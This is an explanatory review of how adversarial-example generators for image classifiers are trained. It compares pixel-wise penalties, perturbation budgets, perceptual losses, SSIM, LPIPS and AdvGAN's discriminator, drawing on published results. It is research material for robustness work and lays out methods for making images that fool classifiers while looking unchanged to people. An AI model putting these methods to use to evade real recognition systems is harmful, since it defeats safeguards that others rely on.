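# Training losses for adversarial-example generators: pixel-wise and perceptual losses, image quality and diversity

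## What is an adversarial-example generator, and what goes into its training loss?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although it still looks ordinary to a person. The best-known illustration, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), starts with a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels correctly. When a faint pattern that looks like static is added, the photograph looks almost the same to the eye, but the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in deep networks and found that the same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different images. The difference between the altered image and the clean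 one is called the perturbation, and the classifier under attack is called the target model.

Most adversarial attacks compute a perturbation separately for each image. A smaller group trains a second neural network, the generator, to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. What the generator learns to output depends on its training loss, the number that training reduces, and researchers have defined this loss in quite different ways.

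### Targets, access and success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the classifier must give the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can always get an untargeted example by running a targeted attack for each wrong label and keeping the result closest to the clean image.

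In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its parameters, and can compute how its output responds to every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, and sometimes not even those. Black-box attackers usually rely on transfer, which means they build adversarial examples against a classifier they do have, called a surrogate model, and count on the same images fooling the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and puts generators in their own category. Generators fall partly between white-box and black-box attacks, because the attacker needs access to the inside of some classifier during training but not afterwards. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) calls this setting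 "semi-whitebox".

Papers score attacks in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) defines the fooling rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes under the attack. Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of adversarial images that the model mislabels. If a classifier is right on 75% of clean images, an attack that does nothing has a fooling rate of 0%, but its success rate is 25% if the test set includes the images the classifier already got wrong. The gap is small for accurate classifiers.

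### How large is a perturbation?

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, here brightness values from 0 to 255, and a perturbation is a list of changes to them. Three ways of measuring its size dominate this literature. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change at all. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add them up, take the square root. The L∞ norm is the single largest change. For a grey image of only four pixels:

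| Changes to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 10, −10, 10, −10 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 20, −20, 20, −20 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

One bright speck and a mild checkerboard over the whole image can both have an L2 norm of 40, although they look very different. L2 also grows with image size if each value changes by the same amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 10 gives an L2 norm of about 3,880, while L∞ stays at 10.

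Attackers usually set their limit in L∞, which caps the change to any single pixel value. On the 0–255 scale, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) allow a change of up to 10 in *NAG*, and Wang and colleagues allow up to 16 in their benchmark. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, but acknowledged that no distance metric perfectly measures what people see. Interest in perceptual losses comes from this limitation.

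### One image at a time, or one network for all of them

A per-image attack treats the adversarial image x′ itself as the unknown. In the version of Szegedy and colleagues, as Carlini and Wagner restate it, the attacker looks for the x′ that minimises

c × ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′)

where x is the clean image, the first part is the squared L2 distance, the second part is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels over many steps. Other attacks fix a limit and move within it. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel once, up or down, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error; iterative versions take many small steps and pull the image back inside the limit after each. As *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) sets out, every step costs a forward pass through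 the classifier to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. Wang and colleagues run 10 steps per image for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Then the next image starts from zero.

To build a generator, the attacker trains the weights of a network g. The attacker passes a batch of clean images through g, feeds the outputs to a classifier whose weights stay frozen, computes the loss, and backpropagates it through the classifier to adjust g. After enough batches, the attacker can use g on new images without the classifier. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, compared this to artistic style transfer, where a network that applies the style in one pass had replaced slow optimisation for each picture. Xiao and colleagues generated 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds with their generator, while per-image optimisation took over three hours.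 These times exclude training the generator, and the one-step gradient method took only 0.06 seconds.

With a generator, the attacker cannot retry on an individual image. A per-image attack can keep running until the classifier's label flips, or restart with a different c. A generator uses the same weights for every image, and training fits those weights to the average over a training set. An attacker who wants the outputs to look clean, or to differ from one another, has to build that into the loss or the network's design.

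Some recent attacks share features of both per-image attacks and trained generators. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses a pretrained generative model but optimises each image separately in that model's internal code, so it is a per-image attack as defined above. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) trains a generator and applies it several times, feeding each output into the next pass.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, can fool a classifier when added to almost any photograph. Early in 2017, Baluja and Fischer published their generators, which used a pixel-wise squared error to keep the images similar. In August 2017, Hayes and Danezis trained a network to produce universal perturbations in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. That December, Poursaeed and colleagues replaced the similarity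 penalty with a hard limit on the perturbation, and Mopuri and colleagues set out to learn a whole distribution of universal perturbations. In January 2018, Xiao and colleagues added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell perturbed images from clean ones. They named the result AdvGAN after generative adversarial networks (GANs), from which they took the idea.

### The objective and its three terms

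Nearly all of these training losses fit one template:

loss = attack term + α × similarity term + β × diversity term, subject to a perturbation budget

The weights α and β set how much each term counts against the attack, and training minimises the sum.

The attack term is low when the classifier's output or internal values have changed in the way the attacker wants. Without this term, a generator can do no better than copy its input. The similarity term rises as the generator's output becomes less like the clean image. If the attacker leaves out both this term and the budget, a generator can reach a low loss by drawing a different animal over the panda, which the classifier would then label correctly. The diversity term rises as the generator's outputs become more like each other. The other two terms don't penalize a generator for applying the same successful pattern to every image.

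A budget is a hard limit on the perturbation, whereas a similarity term adds a penalty for distortion to the loss. When the term's weight α is small, a large distortion can still lower the total loss if it makes misclassification surer. With a budget, distortion within the limit carries no penalty, and distortion beyond it is not allowed, however much it would improve the attack term. Attackers enforce the limit on the generator's output, separately from the loss. Suppose the limit is 10 and the largest change in the raw output is 25. Scaling multiplies the whole perturbation by 0.4, which preserves its shape. Clipping reduces only the values beyond 10, which flattens the peaks. Mopuri and colleagues instead build the limit into the network's last layer, using a function that outputs values between −1 and 1, which they then multiply by 10.

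Few methods use the whole template. Baluja and Fischer use an attack term and a similarity term but no budget, and Poursaeed and colleagues objected that people might notice the perturbations without a fixed bound. Their own generator has a budget, and its loss contains only an attack term. Mopuri and colleagues add a diversity term but no similarity term. Wang and colleagues describe two similar later generators whose raw perturbations have no bound, and for one of them they mention a projection that brings the result back within the limit. When a method relies on the budget alone, the loss doesn't favor one kind of distortion over another, and the look of the images is a by-product of whatever fools the classifier.

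### Three uses of feature distance

Each of the three loss terms can be computed on pixels, classifier outputs or features. A neural network is a chain of functions, which Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) write in *Adversarial Examples* as f(x) = f⁽³⁾(f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x))). Each function is a layer that takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. An image's features at an intermediate layer are the numbers that layer outputs, usually written φ(x). The feature distance between two images is the distance between their features at the same layer of the same network, often measured with L2.

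This one measurement serves three purposes, and papers tend to call all of them a "feature loss" or something close to it.

| Purpose | Features that the loss compares | Training makes the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity (perceptual loss) | clean image and adversarial image | small |
| Attack (feature-separation loss) | clean image and adversarial image | large |
| Diversity | two outputs of the generator | large |

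The use of perceptual losses to measure image similarity comes from image processing. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016) describes networks trained to match the features of a desired image, which a fixed, pretrained "loss network" computes. Earlier networks were trained to match the image's pixels. Baluja and Fischer mentioned such a loss as an option for adversarial generators but used L2 because it was simpler.

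For an attack, training maximises the distance between image features instead of minimising it. Wang and colleagues list one generator that does this, LTP (Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations), which compares the features of the clean and adversarial images. The hope is that moving a classifier's intermediate features far enough will also change its label. For diversity, Mopuri and colleagues add two different perturbations to the same photograph and push the features of the two results apart.

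The three purposes conflict. A perceptual loss and a feature-separation loss are the same quantity with opposite signs, so on the same layer of the same network, with equal weights, they would cancel exactly. Anyone who wants both has to compute them on different layers or networks, or give one of them more weight. A strong diversity term also conflicts with a perceptual loss on the same features, because if two outputs for one image are a distance D apart in feature space, then by the triangle inequality at least one of them is D/2 or more from the clean image.

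### What goes in and what comes out

Some generators redraw the whole image, and others output only a perturbation that the attacker adds to the clean image. Baluja and Fischer described both. Poursaeed and colleagues chose the perturbation because it gave them better control over the size of the change, while *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) uses a generator that produces the adversarial image directly. A generator that redraws the image must first learn, through the loss, to copy it, unless a projection step keeps the output close to the original. A perturbation generator doesn't have to learn this because its output is added to the clean image, and with small initial weights it starts training from something close to that image. *AT-GAN* (2019) draws its adversarial images from a generative model instead of perturbing an existing photograph.

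Generators also differ in their inputs. A deterministic generator computes x′ = g(x), so it always gives the same output for the same image. A generator with a random input computes x′ = g(x, z), where z is a list of random numbers drawn afresh on each run, so it can give many outputs for one image. The generator of Mopuri and colleagues takes no image, only a z of ten random numbers, and each draw yields a universal perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues also feed noise to a generator to make a universal perturbation, but they sample the noise once and keep it fixed, so the generator produces one pattern.

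A fixed generator without a random input therefore gives exactly one adversarial example per image. The training loss, perceptual or otherwise, affects which example that is but cannot increase the number. Extra inputs allow more outputs per image. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *AI-GAN*, supply a target class along with the image, and the generator in *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) takes a target image, so one photograph can yield as many outputs as the attacker has targets, but still only one for each target.

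The word "diverse" is therefore ambiguous. Baluja and Fischer claim "exceptional diversity of output" for generators that have no random input, so they can only mean differences from one image to the next or between separately trained generators. Any generator that takes the image as input can have diversity across inputs, meaning different outputs for different images. Diversity across noise draws, meaning different outputs for the same image, requires a random input. Label diversity is the number of different wrong labels that the adversarial examples produce. It need not follow from either of the other two, because a generator could vary its patterns a great deal and still make the classifier give every image the same wrong label.

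## What does a pixel-wise loss make the generator do?

Baluja and Fischer call their generators Adversarial Transformation Networks (ATNs). They set no perturbation budget, so an ATN's output stays close to the clean image mainly because a pixel-wise similarity term penalises the difference. Their experiments therefore test the effect of such a term fairly directly.

### The ATN loss

For one clean image x and one target class t, the loss is

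β × L2(x, x′) + L2(y′, r(y, t))

Here x′ is the generator's output, and y and y′ are the classifier's lists of class probabilities for x and x′. The similarity term on the left compares the two images pixel by pixel. The attack term on the right compares y′ with r(y, t), the list of probabilities the attacker wants. The weight β serves the same purpose as α in the template above.

For r(y, t), Baluja and Fischer mostly keep the classifier's output for the clean image and change only which class ranks first, rather than making the obvious choice of probability 1 for the target class and 0 for everything else. They replace the target class's probability with 1.5 times the largest probability in the list, then rescale the list to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 3 the probabilities 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants a 7. The 0.05 becomes 1.20,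 and rescaling gives 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8".

This reranking probably also lets the generator change the image less, because a classifier that still ranks "3" second is likely responding to something that still resembles a 3. *Learning to Attack* (Baluja and Fischer, 2018), the conference version of the work, describes ATNs as minimally perturbing both the image and the classifier's outputs. The method also needs no labels for the training images, because the classifier's outputs supply the target.

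Baluja and Fischer wrote that the similarity term would ideally match human perception closely, but they used the simpler L2 distance for all their results.

### The trade-off on handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. Baluja and Fischer tried three generator architectures and three values of β. For each combination, they trained ten generators, one per target digit. Each generator redraws the whole image. The table gives the average share of test images to which the classifier assigned the target label.

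| Generator architecture | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional throughout | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Cutting β to a tenth raised the success rate by 25 to 27 percentage points in every row. The digits became less faithful to the originals as β fell. At the highest β, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that a generator had turned into a successful 1, but they did find some at the two lower values.

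The generators left the large areas around the digits empty, without the scattered specks common in earlier attacks, and often darkened patches of the light strokes. Reranking kept the classifier's original label in second place for 92% to 98% of the successful examples.

Baluja and Fischer also passed images through all ten generators in a row, each working on the previous one's output. Every generator in the chain succeeded for 741 of 1,000 images, compared with 283 when each received the original image. But the digits faded at each step, and by the ninth, most were badly degraded and usually unrecognisable. Each generator's similarity term measures the distance from the image it receives, so the loss doesn't penalise the total drift from the original digit.

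### Twenty generators for photographs

The larger experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the classifier Inception ResNet v2, which misclassifies about a fifth of clean validation images. Baluja and Fischer trained five kinds of generator for four target classes each. Three redraw the photograph, and two output a perturbation to add to it. The names in the table refer mainly to how each generator enlarges its features back to full image size. "Deconvolution" is a learned enlarging layer, and "pretrained" means the generator's early layers start with weights copied from the classifier.

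| Generator | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws: pretrained, deconvolution | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Redraws: resizing | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Redraws: deconvolution | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Perturbation: pretrained, deconvolution | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation: fully connected | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

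The volcano column is odd because the perturbation generators failed on the only class Baluja and Fischer had used to tune β and the other settings. The redrawing generators reached 87% to 91% on volcano, so the class can't be especially hard. More likely, training failed in those two cases.

Baluja and Fischer conclude that redrawing is the better approach, but the table reports success rates without the distances between the original and generated images. They also note that the perturbation generators preserved the original photographs much better, so some of the advantage of redrawing may come from changing the image more.

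### Why squared error smooths edges

Suppose a pixel lies on the boundary between a black region (0) and a white one (1), and the generator no longer has the boundary's exact position. The correct value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the generator outputs 1, the squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Outputting 0 gives the same average. Outputting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. Training therefore favours grey, even though the correct value is never grey. When this happens to every pixel along an edge, the edge blurs.

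Squared error is likewise lowest at the average whenever several outputs are plausible. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, say this is why networks trained on Euclidean distance produce blurry pictures. They used absolute error (L1) instead, which is lowest at the median. If a pixel has a 60% chance of being white (1) and a 40% chance of being black (0), the best output is 0.6 under squared error and 1 under absolute error. L1 reduces the blur but doesn't remove it. When they trained a network with L1 alone to draw aerial photographs from maps, people took its pictures for real ones in 0.8% of trials. Adding a discriminator raised this to 18.9%. L1 also tended to produce greyish colours, for the same reason that it blurs edges.

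A map is compatible with many different aerial photographs, but an ATN receives the image it has to reproduce, and a perfect copy would have no pixel error. So it isn't obvious why an ATN would have any uncertainty to average over.

Baluja and Fischer attribute the blur to the architecture. All their generators that redraw photographs lost high-frequency detail (sharp edges and fine texture). These generators first shrink the image to a coarse grid of features, which loses the exact position of edges. The L2 term then penalises a confident guess about where an edge was, so the generator learns to smooth the edge. On this account, blur requires both an architecture that loses information and a loss that rewards averaging.

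One of their comparisons supports this. They trained one version of the pretrained deconvolution design to redraw images and another to output perturbations, using the same loss, and the perturbation version preserved the photographs much better. Its output is added to the clean image, so the original edges survive even if the network can't reproduce them. Isola and colleagues get some of the same benefit from skip connections, which carry early features to later layers without passing them through the coarse grid.

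Baluja and Fischer also noticed that, in a photograph of a dog, many of the generators barely altered the sky but changed the edges of the dog's face substantially. Their explanation is that the generators can't reduce the reconstruction error at edges below a certain level anyway, so they can put the adversarial signal there.

This explanation seems incomplete. In the black-or-white example, moving the output away from 0.5 by d raises the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.25 + d². At a pixel in a clear sky, where the generator can reproduce the value exactly, the same move raises the error from 0 to d². The increase is d² in both cases, so the error already present at an edge doesn't reduce the penalty for further changes there. Perhaps the classifier reacts more strongly to changes of the same size around edges, but the experiments don't test this.

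### Artefacts that come from the architecture

The two redrawing designs with deconvolution also tended to leave checkerboard patterns in the photographs. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced such patterns to deconvolution itself. Roughly, each point in the small grid contributes to a square of pixels in the larger image. If the squares are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap unevenly. Along one dimension, some pixels fall within twice as many squares as their neighbours, and in two dimensions, up to four times as many.

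In their experiments, the patterns appeared in generators with random weights, before any training, so the training loss could not have caused them. The patterns disappeared when the researchers enlarged the grid by ordinary resizing and then applied a convolution.

A loss can still contribute to checkerboard patterns if its gradient passes through a convolutional layer, because backpropagating through that layer is itself a deconvolution. Odena and colleagues found that a discriminator could produce checkerboards in a generator's images this way. A pixel-wise term can't have this effect because it doesn't pass through another network, but an attack term that passes through a classifier might.

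Baluja and Fischer's resizing design avoided the checkerboards, but the images it produced were very smooth. It used bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring values. Odena and colleagues had trouble with bilinear resizing in their own models and suspected that it might suppress fine detail too strongly. The resizing may therefore have contributed to the smoothness, along with squared error.

The fully connected perturbation generator also added much the same faint ball to every photograph when the target was a soccer ball. Baluja and Fischer think the likely cause is the final layer, which has a separate weight for each pixel and colour channel and so can produce the same picture in the same place every time.

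### A hard limit in place of a penalty

Poursaeed and colleagues dropped the similarity term from the loss. In their method, Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), the generator outputs a perturbation f(x), which they multiply by

min(1, ε / ‖f(x)‖)

where ε is the largest norm they permit. They add the result to the clean image and clip any pixel value that falls outside the valid range. They describe this as scaling to a fixed norm, although the formula only shrinks perturbations that are too large and leaves weaker ones alone.

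The remaining term, the attack term, is −log(H) for untargeted attacks, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the correct label. If the classifier assigns probability p to the correct class, then H is −log p. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.01, H rises from 0.11 to 4.6, and the attack term falls from 2.25 to −1.53.

A looser limit on pixel changes makes the attack stronger, much as a smaller β does for an ATN. As the maximum change to any pixel value rose from 7 to 10 and then 13 out of 255, the fooling rate on the classifier Inception-v3 rose from 85.3% to 98.3% and then 99.5%. On VGG-16, an older classifier, it rose from 66.9% to 80.8% and then 88.5%.

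The choice of norm changed what the perturbations looked like. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators for universal perturbations under an L2 limit of 2,000 and an L∞ limit of 10. The L2 pattern contained a bird-like shape in one corner, while the L∞ pattern spread over the whole image. An L2 limit applies to the image as a whole, so a generator can make large changes in one region if it changes the rest very little. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 2,000 allows a typical change of about 5 per value, but individual values can change far more. An L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another.

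A generator trained with a soft penalty can reach a low average loss by barely changing nine images out of ten and badly distorting the other. A hard budget prevents this by capping the change to every image.

An advantage of the penalty is that it keeps falling as the perturbation shrinks, so the generator can learn to leave an image nearly clean when the classifier is easy to fool on it. Under a budget, that image is likely to get a full-strength perturbation like the rest. AdvGAN, the generator of Xiao and colleagues, compromises with an L2 penalty that applies only to perturbations above a chosen size.

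ε is also easier to set than β. A limit of 10 out of 255 means the same thing for any image, but the effect of β depends on the scale of the attack term and on how the loss adds up pixel errors. An image for Inception ResNet v2 has 268,203 values, while an MNIST digit has 784. If the loss sums the squared errors, changing every value by the same amount adds 342 times as much to the loss for the Inception image.

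Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *An Autoencoder-based Method for Targeted Attack on Deep Neural Network Models*, propose a rule for choosing the weight. Their generator, AE4DNN, redraws images as most ATNs do, and its loss for one image is

(1 − β)/d × ‖x − x′‖² + β × cross-entropy(y′, t)

where d is the number of pixels. Dividing by d turns the squared distance into an average per pixel, and β now weights the attack term, the reverse of its role in an ATN. The rule is to compute both terms for the untrained generator and choose β small enough that the pixel term is at least as large as the attack term. On MNIST this gave an upper bound of about 0.015. That only narrows the search, because at 0.006 the average distance already exceeded what Nguyen and colleagues considered acceptable.

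The generator was trained on 1,000 images with 7 as the only target label. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.005 led to the usual trade-off: the number of successful examples rose from 62 to 661, but their average L2 distance also rose, from 4.56 to 6.34. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these distances suggest, 6.34 corresponds to a large change, typically nearly a quarter of the full range at every pixel.

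On new images, AE4DNN succeeded 67.7% of the time, while Nguyen and colleagues' own run of the redrawing ATN succeeded 39% of the time at almost the same distance. At smaller distances, around 4.7, the rates were 7.5% to 8.5% for AE4DNN and 7.1% for the ATN. Nguyen and colleagues credit the cross-entropy term for the difference. It may well help, but the two losses also scale and weight pixel distance differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect.

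### What pixel distance misses

Penalties and budgets of this kind both compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* points out that two identical images offset by one pixel can therefore have a large per-pixel loss even though they look alike.

Suppose a picture has vertical stripes, each ten pixels wide, that alternate between brightness 100 and 150. Shifting the whole picture one pixel to the right changes one pixel in ten by 50, so the mean squared error is 250. Few people would notice the shift unless they flicked between the two versions. Changing the brightness of every pixel by 12 instead, up or down at random, gives a mean squared error of only 144, although it adds a visible grain to the flat stripes. L∞ also ranks the shift as the larger change, and a limit of 16 would allow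 the noise but not the shift.

Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018) argue in *Structure-Preserving Transformation* that Lp norms, including L2 and L∞, ignore structure that matters to human perception, and that requiring small perturbations restricts adversarial examples more than necessary.

For a generator that redraws the image, the mismatch affects ordinary edges too. A sharp black-to-white edge that is one pixel out of place has a squared error of 1 in each row it crosses. An edge in the right place but blurred by one grey pixel has an error of only 0.25 per row, although a person would probably prefer the sharp edge.

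## What changes when similarity is judged by a perceptual loss?

A perceptual loss compares features instead of pixels, so it can give little or no penalty to an edge that is one pixel out of place. But any loss of this kind also fails to penalize some changes that people would notice, and training can lead the generator to make those changes.

### The feature reconstruction loss

The basic form comes from *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, by Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei. Suppose that layer j of the loss network outputs C grids of numbers, each H by W. Each grid, or channel, roughly records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position. For a clean image x and a generated image x′, the loss is

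‖φⱼ(x′) − φⱼ(x)‖² / (C × H × W)

The result is the average squared difference between the two sets of features. If φⱼ returned the image unchanged, this would be the ordinary mean squared pixel error.

The division matters because layers differ greatly in size. Johnson and colleagues use VGG-16, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, as their loss network. For a 224 by 224 image, the network's second block of layers outputs about 1.6 million numbers and its fifth about 100,000. Without the division, the same average difference would count sixteen times as much in the second block as in the fifth.

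VGG-16 tolerates small shifts partly because it shrinks its grids between blocks, keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two square. In one dimension, with pairs instead of squares, the row 0, 0, 1, 0 shrinks to 0, 1, and so does the row 0, 0, 0, 1. The squared difference between the rows is 2 before shrinking and 0 afterwards. A shift from one pair into the next would still change the shrunken row, so the tolerance is only partial. It increases with depth because each number in a deep layer summarises a larger area.

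To see what each layer retains, Johnson and colleagues took a photograph and searched for another image with matching features at one layer. Matching an early layer tended to produce an image that looked identical to the original. Matching a deep layer preserved the content and overall layout, but not the colour, texture or exact shapes.

A generator that has to match only deep features can recolour and retexture a photograph without increasing the loss much. If it has to match early features, it has much less freedom, and the loss behaves more like a pixel-wise loss, but with a smaller penalty for small displacements.

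### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an older alternative that needs no neural network. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, describe it as a comparison of small patches at the same position in both images. It takes into account their average brightness, their contrast, and whether they get lighter and darker in the same places. In its usual form, the index for one pair of patches is

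(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁) × (2s + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

where μ and μ′ are the mean brightnesses of the two patches, σ² and σ′² are their variances, s is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The SSIM of the whole image is the average over patches. Identical images score 1, so a training loss would use 1 − SSIM.

On a patch with mean brightness 100 and variance 400, raising every pixel by 20 gives an SSIM of 0.98 with the usual constants. Moving every pixel up or down by 20 at random gives about 0.68, although the squared error is 400 in both cases. On a smoother patch with variance 25, the same random noise lowers SSIM to about 0.21. SSIM therefore penalises noise much more in flat areas than in textured ones, whereas squared error penalises it equally everywhere.

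Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) goes back to network features but weights them. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) gives it as

Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) × Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′))‖²

where the outer sum runs over several layers l and the inner one over the positions in each layer. The symbol ⊙ means that each channel's difference gets its own weight. The creators of LPIPS fitted these weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A channel with weight 0.1 contributes a hundredth as much as one with weight 1, because the formula squares the weighted difference. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, and lower values mean more similar images.

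### The conflict inside the attack

A classifier computes its label from its features, so a loss that penalizes changes to features can interfere with the attack. How much it interferes depends on which network supplies the features.

Suppose first that the loss network is the target model itself. Its label for x is h(φⱼ(x)), where φⱼ stands for the layers up to j and h for the rest. If the perceptual loss is zero, h receives the same input for both images and gives the same label. A successful attack therefore always has a nonzero perceptual loss.

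When h is a single linear layer, the minimum is easy to calculate. Say the score for "panda" is 6 points above the score for "gibbon", and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 2. Moving the features by a distance d can close the gap by at most 2d, so any generator must move them by at least 3 to close it, which is a squared distance of 9 before dividing by the layer's size. At an early layer the minimum can be far smaller, because the later layers can amplify a slight difference in features, just as they amplify a slight change to the pixels. An attacker who uses the target as the loss network would therefore do better to match its early layers than its late ones.

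The loss network may be similar to the target, for example when both are classifiers trained on ImageNet. Adversarial examples often transfer between such models, so some perturbations disturb the features of both. The perceptual loss penalises these shared perturbations and favours ones that disturb only the target. This hardly matters to an attacker who has the target model. But an attacker who trains against a surrogate wants perturbations that work on many models, and the perceptual loss could reduce transfer by discouraging them. This is an inference from how the loss works, and an experiment might find that the effect is small.

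The conflict should be weakest when the loss network learned a different task from the target, for example when it recognises objects and the target recognises faces. It probably doesn't disappear, because the early layers of both networks are likely to respond to edges and textures. The loss network also has blind spots, so the generator may produce distortions that people can see but that barely change the loss network's features. A pixel-wise term or a perturbation budget limits how large these distortions can be.

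An ablation in *Latent Transfer Attack* illustrates the trade-off between attack strength and image quality, although the method is a per-image attack rather than a trained generator. More optimisation steps steadily raised transfer to unseen classifiers but worsened LPIPS. Smoothing the perturbation improved the images but sharply reduced transfer.

An attacker can also avoid the conflict by using features only for the attack. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to bring an image's features close to those of a chosen "threat image", and uses a pixel-wise L2 term and clipping to keep the image looking the same. The feature term has twice the weight of the L2 term.

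### AdvGAN: a discriminator as the judge of realism

Like a loss network, the discriminator in AdvGAN, the generator of Xiao and colleagues, is a network that evaluates images. But it trains alongside the generator, so it can learn to detect a checkerboard pattern that the generator keeps leaving. It also receives one image at a time, without the original for comparison, so it measures realism rather than similarity. A clean photograph of a completely different dog would score well, so training needs something else to keep the output close to the original.

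AdvGAN's generator G outputs a perturbation to add to the image. Its full training loss is

L_adv + α × L_GAN + β × L_hinge

with these three parts, each averaged over the training images:

- L_adv = ℓ(x + G(x), t), the classifier's loss for the target label t
- L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), where D is the discriminator's estimate that an image is clean
- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), a penalty on perturbations with an L2 norm above c

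Training adjusts the discriminator to increase L_GAN and the generator to decrease it. If D gives a perturbed image a 10% probability of being clean, the second logarithm in L_GAN is −0.11. If the generator raises that probability to 90%, the logarithm falls to −2.30. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

Xiao and colleagues used a loss from Carlini and Wagner for L_adv, which reaches zero as soon as the target label has the highest score. So once an image fools the classifier with a perturbation within the limit c, L_adv and L_hinge no longer influence it, and only the discriminator still affects how it looks.

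AdvGAN succeeded on 99.3% of attempts against a Wide ResNet classifier of small colour photographs when the attacker had access to that classifier while training the generator. Xiao and colleagues also attacked black-box classifiers by training a copy on the target's outputs and attacking the copy. When they kept updating the copy with the generator's latest outputs, success ranged from 78.5% to 94.0% across five classifiers. With a copy trained only once, it ranged from 10.3% to 87.3%. AdvGAN succeeded much less often against classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, with a success rate between 5.6% and 29.5% when the attacker did not know about this training. It still did better than the fast gradient sign method and per-image optimisation in 14 of 15 comparisons.

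They also compared three losses on MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.3 in every case. With an attack term and a plain L2 penalty, similar to Baluja and Fischer's loss, attacks succeeded 86.2% of the time. Replacing the L2 penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, and then adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

It's surprising that a realism term makes the attack stronger, because adding a term can't improve the best attack possible within the limit. The gain must come from how training proceeds or how the terms balance. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's examples may succeed because they lie closer to real images, but their comparison doesn't test this. It also includes no image-quality results for the three losses, which would be the most useful results for judging the discriminator.

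The gain may not extend to other attacks. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) describes a generator that attacks systems in which several agents share what their sensors detect. Removing its discriminator changed the attack's strength by less than the variation between training runs. However, the discriminator mattered against one of the systems when a defence checked the shared features for signs of tampering.

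### The AdvGAN rating study

To test whether people notice the perturbations, Xiao and colleagues attacked the classifier Inception-v3 with 100 photographs, each with a random wrong label as its target. All 100 attacks succeeded. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each adversarial image next to its original for two seconds and chose the one that looked more realistic. The 50 workers made 500 choices and picked the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

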